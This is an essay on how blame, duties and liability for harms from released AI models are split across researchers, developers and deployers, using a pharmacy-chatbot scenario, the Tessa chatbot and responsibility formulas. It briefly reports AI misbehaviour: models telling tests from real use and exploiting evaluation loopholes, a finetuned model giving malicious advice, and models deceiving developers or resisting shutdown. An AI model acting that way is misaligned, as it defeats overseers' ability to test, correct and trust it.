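# How responsibility for failures of released AI models is divided between researchers and companies

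## The people and organisations between a research paper and an AI product

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Few organisations make one alone. Researchers publish the methods, other researchers collect data, a company trains and tests the model, and often another company builds it into a product for the public. When a released model harms someone, any of these parties may have contributed, and each can blame another. Ethics, the law and research practice each offer ways to divide blame, duties and costs among them, and these do not always lead to the same answer.

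In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the organisations involved as a network. An organisation is upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's work on AI, and the recipient is downstream. Starting from 36 large model makers, they gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The network contains loops because data from a product's users often goes back into improving the underlying model. Describing the path from paper to product as a straight line is therefore a simplification, but it helps show who knows what.

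### One imaginary model, from a paper to a pharmacy

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot for questions about orders and deliveries. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot's answer is yes. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

The model's history starts some years earlier with a paper by three researchers, two at a university and one in a company's research group. It describes a way of training language models on people's ratings so that the replies are friendlier and more fluent. The researchers know how the method performed in their experiments, and may also have noticed that models trained this way agree with users too readily, but they do not know who will use the method or for what. Until they publish the text and some code, they can change anything, including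 whether the paper mentions the weakness. Afterwards they can issue a correction but cannot take the idea back.

Meanwhile, a group at another university has collected questions and answers from public web forums to study how people ask for help. Some of the questions are about medicines. The group knows where the answers came from and that no pharmacist checked them. It can filter those answers out, restrict use through a licence, or write a datasheet, a document listing what a dataset contains, where it came from and how others should use it. Once other people have copied the files, the group has little influence over how they are used beyond the licence and the datasheet.

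A company then trains a model using the method and the forum data. Its engineers know, or could find out, the whole mixture of training data, and they have more control over the model than anyone before or after them. They can drop the forum data, retrain the model, or teach it to refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist. They pass the trained model to the company's safety team, but nobody at this stage is thinking about its use in a pharmacy.

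The safety team, perhaps with an outside evaluator, tests the model before release. Suppose it finds wrong advice about drug combinations in 3 of 100 trials. The team can design safeguards and recommend a delay, while the outside evaluator can usually do little more than report. Their findings go to the managers who decide on the launch. Even careful testers now have weaker evidence than they would like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

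The managers release the model. If they offer it only through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to a model on the developer's own machines, the company can still correct the model or cut off a customer. If they publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, they cannot recall copies already downloaded. Those who build on the model receive the model or access to it, terms of use, and often sparse documentation that may not mention the 3 in 100. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the parties to AI supply chains, describes networks with little documentation or disclosure of what depends on what.

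A small software firm buys access to a model, adds a pharmacy chain's delivery rules and return policy, and sells the chain a finished chatbot. The firm has never seen the model's training data, but it writes the chatbot's standing instructions. A sentence there ruling out medical advice might have prevented the failure.

The pharmacy chain gives customers the chatbot's answers under its own logo. It knows the most about the people at risk, because its customers buy medicines and ask about them. It can restrict the chatbot's topics, route health questions to a pharmacist, or switch the chatbot off within minutes. However, it cannot retrain the model and may not know which model it is running.

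Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same mismatch in general terms: developers know their models' limitations but not how they will be used, while the firms using the models know the uses but may not know about failures found earlier in the supply chain. They say risks stay hidden because companies keep knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons, because some do not realise they have created a risk, and because some risks appear only when components are combined. The last reason fits the pharmacy well, since unchecked forum answers, a tendency to agree and a missing instruction might each have been tolerable alone.

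Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that organisations using AI need a way to report problems back to whichever supplier can best fix them. If a pharmacy using an AI product doesn't pass on a customer's complaint, the same fault remains in every other product built on the model.

### A real chain: the Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a rule-based program, which picks from prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers.

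According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in May 2023, and it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

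Responsibility for an earlier complaint is even harder to assign. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's founder attributed the wording to the prewritten script; Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. What the researchers originally built is also disputed. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points to a "proprietary AI algorithm" in Tessa and concludes that the chatbot was not truly rule-based. If correct, this weakens Fitzsimmons-Craft's statement that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails". NEDA took Tessa offline, though by its own account it did not know how the software had changed.

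### One organisation, several positions

The pharmacy story gives nearly every job to a different organisation, but in practice one organisation often does several. Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Brown distinguishes three kinds of system: those a company builds in-house, those that call another firm's model through an API, and those a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. A company that builds in-house knows both the training data and the product, so "we could not have known how anyone would use it" is a much weaker defence.

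Company research groups further complicate the division between researchers and companies. Their members belong to the research community because, like university staff, they publish papers and datasets for other researchers to use, but they also work for the firm that sells the product. The third author of the imaginary paper might work for the company that trained the model. This person contributed a general method to the paper with no particular use in view, but may also have heard about the launch at work and been able to warn the safety team. Responsibility therefore depends much less on whether someone's job title is "researcher" than on what they knew and could change when making a particular choice.

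Some evidence suggests that what companies disclose depends on whether they provide or deploy an AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. This pattern is consistent with companies further downstream being less aware of failures. But five companies account for 76% of the incidents, so the gap may partly reflect other characteristics of those companies.

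### Developer, deployer and upstream supplier

A developer is the organisation that trains a model and makes it available. A deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use in a product, service or decision. An upstream supplier is anyone who supplied part of the system, such as a dataset, a method or a base model. In the pharmacy case, the two research teams are upstream suppliers, the company that trained the model is the developer (and also an upstream supplier to the software firm), and the pharmacy chain is the deployer. The software firm, which sits between the developer and the pharmacy chain, is harder to classify. Reed and colleagues would call it the deployer and the pharmacy chain the "user".

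The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. Its main term is "provider", which the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* defines as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not for payment. An organisation can therefore be a provider without training anything. If one company builds a general-purpose model for a second company, which then places it on the EU market, the second company is the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

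Training a model does not make someone a provider if the model never reaches the market or enters service. The consolidated text of July 2026, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

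Under the Act, a "deployer" is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The pharmacy chain is therefore a deployer. It may also be a provider, because it had the chatbot built and runs it under its own logo. The software firm is a "downstream provider" because it builds another company's model into its own system. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the term also applies when a firm made the model itself. The Act does not define upstream suppliers as such, and publishing a dataset does not by itself make its builder a provider or deployer.

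These distinctions are hard to apply even when the Act's text is available. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models use the Act's definitions to label the providers and deployers in a sample of incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.86 to 0.92 on providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers.

### Five things that "responsibility" can mean

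Knowing each party's position is not enough to determine what it is responsible for, partly because "responsible" has several senses. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and set out conditions for each sense. Their categories do not exactly match the five below, but most of the conditions still apply.

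| Sense | What it requires | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the harm | One's conduct was part of what produced it | Possibly everyone, from the paper's authors to the pharmacy |
| Deserving blame | One caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a standard of care | Perhaps the software firm, if it saw the chatbot answering drug questions and did nothing |
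| Having a duty to prevent harm | A role, a law or ordinary morality required precautions beforehand | The pharmacy and developer most plausibly; the dataset builders more doubtfully |
| Having to answer for it (accountability) | Someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences | The pharmacy to its regulator; the safety team to its managers |
| Having to pay (liability) | A legal rule assigns the cost of compensation or repair | Whichever party the applicable law picks out |

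Porter and colleagues use a test for causation known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The forum data counts as a cause if the other conditions in such a set would not have produced the wrong answer without it. It need not be the main cause or the last one. A great many contributions can pass this test, so showing that a dataset helped cause a harm is little evidence that its makers deserve blame. Blame depends largely on foreseeability, which here means whether they knew, or should have known, that publishing unchecked answers could lead to this kind of injury.

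Duties exist before anyone is hurt, and a party can breach one without harm ever following. Accountability, for its part, does not imply guilt. A company may have to explain itself to a regulator and turn out to have acted well. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for deserving blame, so the word needs care when reading across sources.)

An employer can be liable for harm without having caused it or being to blame for it. If a pharmacist carelessly gives a customer the wrong drug, the pharmacy may have to pay even if its managers did nothing blameworthy, because vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is true of the negligent employee but too strict for the employer. *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical systems, allows that a party can be vicariously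 responsible without any causal contribution.

### Does responsibility begin at deployment?

Some argue that the deployer should be responsible because it decides how a model is used. The same model can write a delivery notice or answer a question about blood thinners, and the deployer chooses which of these the public will get. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, includes a comment in which the Center for Data Innovation argues that regulators should concentrate on operators, who make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. A researcher who publishes a general method cannot list its future uses, let alone supervise them. The deployer is also the party that an injured customer can find.

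The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 includes a narrower version of this idea. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it proposes that states should not penalise developers for third parties' unlawful conduct involving their models. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the framework's recommendations as nonbinding. The recommendations may not cover the pharmacy case, where nobody set out to misuse the model.

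The opposing view is that everyone in the chain is responsible in proportion to what they do. NTIA grants that deployment matters, but points out that developers make critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Only the developer could have seen the 3 errors in 100 and retrained the model. If responsibility starts with the pharmacy, nobody with that knowledge has to act on it. Reed and colleagues, for example, would keep the regulated business using the AI primarily responsible, but add duties for others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

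The two camps sometimes use "responsibility" in different senses. Someone can consistently hold that the pharmacy alone should compensate the customer and that the developer still had a duty to disclose its test results. The harder disagreement is over whether people further upstream, such as the forum-data group, owe anything to a stranger who later asks a chatbot about ibuprofen, or only owe other researchers an honest description of what they made.

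## Why responsibility is hard to locate when many people build one system

If the customer in the pharmacy case asks who is to blame for her bleeding, she will find two research teams, a developer, a software firm and a pharmacy chain. None of them decided to give her bad advice, and most did something that seemed harmless at the time. This is the many-hands problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can fairly hold any one of them responsible for all of it.

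In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many different ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. He thought that the two usual answers, blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone together, both distort what responsibility means.

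### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Leaders have limited control over what their subordinates do, even though they are the obvious people to blame. They can also be surprisingly willing to accept blame. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson notes that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else at fault often stops once the leader has done so.

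Blaming the organisation as a whole has a different fault, because it makes either every member equally to blame or none, including those who argued against the bad decision. Thompson doesn't object to fining an organisation or making it pay compensation, but he thinks this isn't enough, because individual members bear much of any penalty and individual officials have to carry out any reform.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) instead asks about each person separately. People are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it, by something they did or failed to do, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which excuses to accept.

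If the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" clears one person, it also clears each possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it when no other sufficient cause was present. Under this test, the group that published the forum data could not escape responsibility by pointing to a rival group with similar data.

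Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for an employee's mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive should have expected mistakes of that kind, as when strong incentives to finish quickly make shortcuts on safety likely. The developer in the pharmacy case could not have predicted this customer or her question, but its own tests had found the same kind of mistake.

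People who say they had no choice usually had options they disliked. Thompson says US regulators may have had to accept the risks of deep-water drilling, but they could have insisted that oil companies spend more on safety.

He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the customer's bleeding has many causes, but a few identifiable managers are probably responsible for the decision to sell access to the model without passing on the test result.

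This gets further than the phrase "many hands" suggests, but Thompson admits that the damage from a large failure can exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong. (Other researchers have since proposed formulas for each person's share.) He therefore proposes that an investigation find out who did what, and that the organisation then appoint particular people to monitor and correct its structure. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure. These overseers, like an AI lab's safety team, need both independence and inside knowledge, but the two conflict because much of the knowledge comes from friendly colleagues.

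An investigation that does not name individuals is little help in locating responsibility. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report states that "information was not shared", and Thompson complains that a reader who wants to redesign the system cannot tell who failed to share it.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers and the Therac-25

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, the treatment of errors as unavoidable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, updated all four for machine learning.

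One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reported that it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. In one fault, the program could miss a correction that the operator typed quickly. The machine could then fire a beam meant for X-ray treatment without the metal target that belongs in its path.

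Many people contributed to the Therac-25 accidents. AECL, the manufacturer, had reused code from earlier machines. According to BTW Media, the older Therac-20 had a related fault, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam, and AECL did not carry all of these over to the Therac-25. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key, a change that *The Operator Interface* links to several of the accidents. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching resource, also lists as factors unreported accidents and an unplugged camera that would have let an operator see a patient in trouble.

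All of these people helped cause the harm in Thompson's sense, but they do not deserve equal blame. It was reasonable to ask for faster data entry, but not to rely on software, without adequate checks, for protection that circuits used to provide. Leveson and Turner attribute the overdoses mainly to software errors and to the manufacturer's failure to follow proper engineering practice, although operators sometimes made mistakes too. The number of contributors made the blame harder to trace, and so did the lack of an official investigation. Without one, *Medical Devices*, a later account based on Leveson and Turner's article, can give only partial information on how AECL managed and checked the software.

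A programmer who calls an error a bug may suggest that it was bound to happen. Nobody could have promised that the Therac-25's software would be free of errors, and it did contain some, but AECL could have planned for them. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it, and the program lacked self-checks that would have detected its errors. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof of safety.

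Developers can more plausibly excuse failures as unavoidable in machine learning than in other software, because some wrong outputs are a normal part of how these models work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Its developer can describe each missed cancer as one of the expected errors and, if accuracy later drops, can blame a bug. But a company that knows its model gives wrong drug advice in 3 of 100 trials has foreseen that kind of error. The remaining question is whether it was careless to release the model with that error rate.

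Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for a failure to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet is a cause, but it has no intentions and cannot deserve blame. The Therac-25 radiation machine fits this comparison only loosely, because when problems began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and did not look at the software. The computer becomes a scapegoat mainly in retellings where "a software error killed patients" is the whole explanation and the people who left software out of the safety analysis are not mentioned. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes it easier to blame the computer, since developers and commentators already describe the systems as intelligent.

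Software companies of the 1990s kept extensive property rights over their programs while their licences disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is closer to a counterexample, because one manufacturer, AECL, sold the hardware and software together and a regulator could press it for changes. Leveson and Turner describe how AECL, after dealing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a group of users, announced modifications in February 1987 that included a circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The FDA also changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped.

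### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because that person could predict and control what the machine did. But the behavior of a machine that learns may come from its experience rather than from anything a programmer wrote. Matthias argued that if nobody could have predicted or controlled what the machine did, nobody meets the conditions for blame, even though someone was injured.

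A case is a many-hands problem if one person with all the parties' knowledge and powers would have prevented the harm, and a responsibility gap if even that person could not have prevented it.

The pharmacy case is therefore a many-hands case. Someone who knew about both the 3 errors in 100 and the customers' questions about medicines would have added an instruction against medical advice or delayed the launch. Tessa looks similar, since Cass knew about the generated answers and NEDA knew how vulnerable the users were. Bias that passes from one company's model into another's product is usually a many-hands problem too. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can meet.

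*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites an experiment that is a better candidate for a responsibility gap. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on a narrow set of insecure code, and it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. If a company had discovered this in a product before the researchers published their result in 2025, it could have said with some justice that nobody had foreseen it. A company that does the same thing today has been warned, so documenting a failure can close at least some gaps.

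In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart (2022) distinguishes between harm caused by many contributors and harm caused by several factors combining in a way nobody anticipated. In the second case, each company might understand its own component well, and pooling their knowledge might still not reveal the danger.

The idea of a responsibility gap is also open to objection, because developers release models knowing that they cannot fully predict them. By Thompson's standard, they need only have expected mistakes of the relevant kind to be responsible. This is convincing for invented facts, biased outputs and bad medical advice, all of which any developer of a language model should now expect. It is less convincing for entirely new kinds of behaviour, where the most one can reasonably say is that the developer had a duty to watch for surprises and keep some means of stopping the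 model.

### Suppliers that never hand the component over

Nissenbaum recognized that software companies build other people's modules into their products, but in the cases she had in mind, one vendor usually assembled the finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this description is out of date. A developer whose app uses a model through an API never receives the model, and the supplier can change the model, alter the terms or withdraw the service.

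A large supplier also has so many customers that it hardly depends on any one of them, whereas a customer's product may not work at all without the supplier. This lets suppliers impose standard contracts in which they keep control and disclaim responsibility. Today's suppliers have day-to-day control of their models, in addition to the legal rights that Nissenbaum's vendors had over programs on their customers' disks. That control makes it harder to morally justify refusing to answer for the results, even if the contract allows it. This argument does not apply to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of this control.

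Cobbe and colleagues' other main point is that a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The chain of companies may also change from one use to the next. Software that detects a face in a video might call a second company's service to identify the person, and then a third company's system to raise an alert.

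This is a serious problem for risk assessments, which require knowledge of both the model and its uses. Even if every company carefully assesses its own part, the combined risk may go unexamined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring suppliers to check who their customers are and what those customers intend to do, though such checks would let a supplier see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

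They argue from how these services work and did not measure how much particular companies can see. Some of the ignorance is also voluntary. They report that AI services typically ran few or no checks on customers' identities or intentions. A supplier that never asked has a much weaker excuse than one that could not have found out.

### What 27 AI engineers left to other people

Thompson remarks that when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to notice it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, offer some evidence of this in AI. They interviewed 27 people on four continents, including company employees, university researchers and open-source contributors, about how they understood their ability and responsibility to address harm.

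The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm. They mostly thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, and almost always someone outside their immediate team. Who that was depended on where they worked in the chain:

- An academic researcher had developed a general procedure for improving the accuracy of models. Apart from the ways people can abuse any machine learning, he saw "nothing that would concern me" in its possible uses. Another participant compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels.
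- An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation disclaimed full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath, because his team had not written it. He also left biased translations to whoever used his work next, and placed the final responsibility on the client who put the service into use.
- A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users. He was still glad that programme managers acted as a buffer between them and the engineers.

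Some of these limits came from employers. One participant said nobody had given him time in his working week to think about responsible AI. Teams gave contractors the ethics paperwork, including model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses and limitations. Other participants worried that raising ethical concerns with every customer would drive business away, or said they could not keep track of thousands of clients.

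Widder and Nafus attribute much of the difficulty to modular software. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided big systems into modules that hide their inner workings, so a programmer can use a module without understanding its contents, or work on one without thinking about the rest. This is sensible because nobody can keep all the details of a large program in mind. It becomes a problem when people divide responsibility in the same way and treat harm as the concern of whoever handles another module. The translation engineer did this with both the framework he had used and the client who would use his work. The interviewers also noticed that participants often described their own choices in the passive voice, as in "the data input was taken from official available sources". Thompson had found the same habit in the September 11 report.

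People who build only one module can still influence how a system is used. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone determined could still have built the missing parts, but it would have taken more work. At another company, an engineer looked through a client's training videos and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the software might report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

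The study cannot show how common these attitudes are, because it interviewed only 27 people, 26 of them men, and recorded what they said about their work rather than what they did. The interviews also took place in 2022 or earlier, before chatbots had made the misuse of general-purpose models widely known. The participants may have been right about some of the limits on their control. A researcher who publishes a training method has less control over a pharmacy's chatbot than the pharmacy does. But several participants moved quickly from saying they had less control than someone else to saying they had none, which does not follow.

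### The operator or the model as the one to blame

When nobody in the chain accepts responsibility, blame can fall on whoever is most visible. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied the history of aircraft autopilots, argued in 2019 that this is often the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what the automated system did. She called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

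Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued in November 2026 that AI safety has reversed this, so that the model now gets blamed instead of the people behind it. In Singhal's account, a model's judgment comes from people, who write its training data, rank its outputs, draft the principles it should follow and set the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Yet when a model breaks one of these principles or crosses one of these thresholds, people say it "went rogue", as if it had acted alone. The developer then adds a safeguard or tightens a threshold, and nobody examines the decisions that led to the failure.

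The evidence comes mainly from company policies and laws. OpenAI's safety framework covers a model's ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, and Google DeepMind's discusses models that interfere with attempts to shut them down. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a "critical safety incident" if this happens outside testing and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition does not mention whoever prompted or configured the model.

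These texts show that companies and lawmakers describe some failures as things a model does, but not that people stop looking for a human culprit when something goes wrong. The California law also requires developers to report such incidents and penalises those that fail to, so its description of the model's conduct determines when a company must act. Singhal accepts part of this, limiting the claim to how people explain failures, "if not in law". Singhal also considers the objection that safety frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and assign responsibility within the company, and replies that the developer still chooses which risks to count and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. This is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it holds whether or not anyone blames the model.

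The Tessa chatbot does not fit either theory well. It answered users directly, so there was no operator to take the blame, and the organisations involved argued over one another's decisions instead of just blaming the software. Elish's theory applies best where a person, such as a pilot or a radiation machine operator, supervises an automated system. Singhal's is more plausible where a model acts for long periods with little supervision and does something startling, but establishing it would require a study of how companies and the press explain real incidents.

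Singhal recommends that incident reports record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. This recommendation is useful even if the theory is wrong. For Tessa, the report would name who at Cass approved the generated answers, who was supposed to tell NEDA, and who read the October 2022 complaint.

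## Measuring each contributor's share of responsibility

Naming everyone who made a relevant decision about Tessa would not show how much responsibility each of them had. Some researchers have tried to calculate this with formulas. Others look at what each party intended, or ask experts and the public.

The formulas are easiest to follow in a version of the pharmacy case where three things go wrong. The forum data contains nothing about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners. The developer's safety team never tests the model on drug combinations. The software firm removes a filter that blocked medical questions, because it also blocked customers asking when their prescriptions would arrive.

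### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test gives odd results in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so nobody seems to have caused the victory.

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, counts an act as a cause if it would have made the difference once certain other facts were changed. No single vote decides an 11–0 election, but if five voters had switched sides, each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Each voter is therefore a cause, though a more remote one than a voter for the winner in a 6–5 election. The paper defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's act would have made the difference. Each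 voter scores 1/6 in the 11–0 election, each voter for the winner scores 1 in the 6–5 election, and anyone who is not a cause scores 0.

In the pharmacy case, the scores depend on how the failures combine. If the harm required all three failures, then filling the gap, running the test or keeping the filter would each have prevented it, so k is 0 and every party scores 1. If any one failure was enough on its own, filling the dataset gap would have prevented the harm only if someone had also run the test and kept the filter, so k is 2 and each party scores 1/3.

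Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" lowers a party's responsibility score by a calculable amount, but never to zero. They acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

### Shapley shares, which add up to one

Three scores of 1 don't determine how to divide a bill. The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of cooperation, always produces shares that add up to the whole. Here, the three failures can be added one at a time in six orders, and a party's share is the fraction of those orders in which adding its failure brings about the harm.

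The Shapley value assigns each of three failures the same share of responsibility whether the harm requires all three or any one is enough. The failures have six possible orders. If all three are required, the last one triggers the harm, and if any one is enough, the first one does. Each failure is last in two of the six orders and first in two, so its share is 1/3 in both cases. However, a single careful party would have saved the customer in the first case, while it would have taken three in the second.

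The Shapley value does better when the parties' positions differ. Suppose that removing the filter was enough by itself to cause the failure, and that the gap and the missed test were also enough together. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives everyone 1/2. The Shapley value gives the software firm 2/3, because removing the filter causes the failure in every order except the two where it comes last, and it gives the other two parties 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses an example with the same pattern and objects that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores that one player belongs to both of the smallest groups responsible for the outcome.

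| What happened | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| The harm required all three failures | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Any one failure was enough | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| The removed filter was enough, and so were the other two failures together | 1/2 each | 2/3 for the filter, 1/6 for each of the others |
| Five managers voted 5–0 to launch, by majority rule | 1/3 each | 1/5 each |
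| Five managers voted 3–2 to launch, by majority rule | 1 for each vote in favour | 1/3 for each vote in favour |

In the 5–0 launch vote, two of the other managers would have to switch before any one manager's vote decided the matter, so k is 2 and each manager scores 1/3. The Shapley value gives each manager 1/5. Under both measures, a manager who votes for a bad launch gets a lower score when more colleagues agree. This is a reasonable way to describe influence but a poor guide to blame, because a manager who knew the launch was dangerous acted no better just because more colleagues voted the same way.

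*A Game-Theoretic Account* points out that Chockler and Halpern designed their degree of responsibility for comparisons between cases, while a Shapley-type value compares the parties within one case. Chockler and Halpern were dissatisfied that a voter scores 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, and they mentioned work on a Shapley-based definition that might distinguish the two.

### Blame depends on what a contributor expected

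Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame separately, as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if he thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live rifle.

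In the earlier case where the harm required all three failures, suppose a researcher in the forum-data group thought there was only a 10% chance that the other two would both happen. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1, although her degree of responsibility turned out to be 1.

The same belief excuses her much less if the dataset gap could have caused the harm alone, because trusting people downstream to be careful is a defence only if their care could have caught the mistake. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the others would both fail and a 90% chance that they would both do their jobs, her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.93.

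The researcher's blame also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from what she believed or what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on his own beliefs, his blame for the patient's death is 0. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make his blame high. Likewise, if the researcher should have put the chance of the other two failures at 60%, her blame in the first version rises from 0.1 to 0.6. In a real dispute, people would argue about the probability, since the calculation is trivial once they agree on it.

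### Duty, power and profit

Chockler and Halpern deliberately excluded intentions and the alternatives open to each party from their measure, and say that both seem necessary for moral judgments. The measure also omits duties unless someone includes them when describing the case. For example, neither the safety team nor the pharmacy's landlord tested the model on drug combinations, but only the team is listed as a contributor, because testing was its job. Someone therefore has to decide who owed what to whom before the calculation starts. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal. This helps explain why people single out a skipped duty as a cause, but someone must still judge what was normal.

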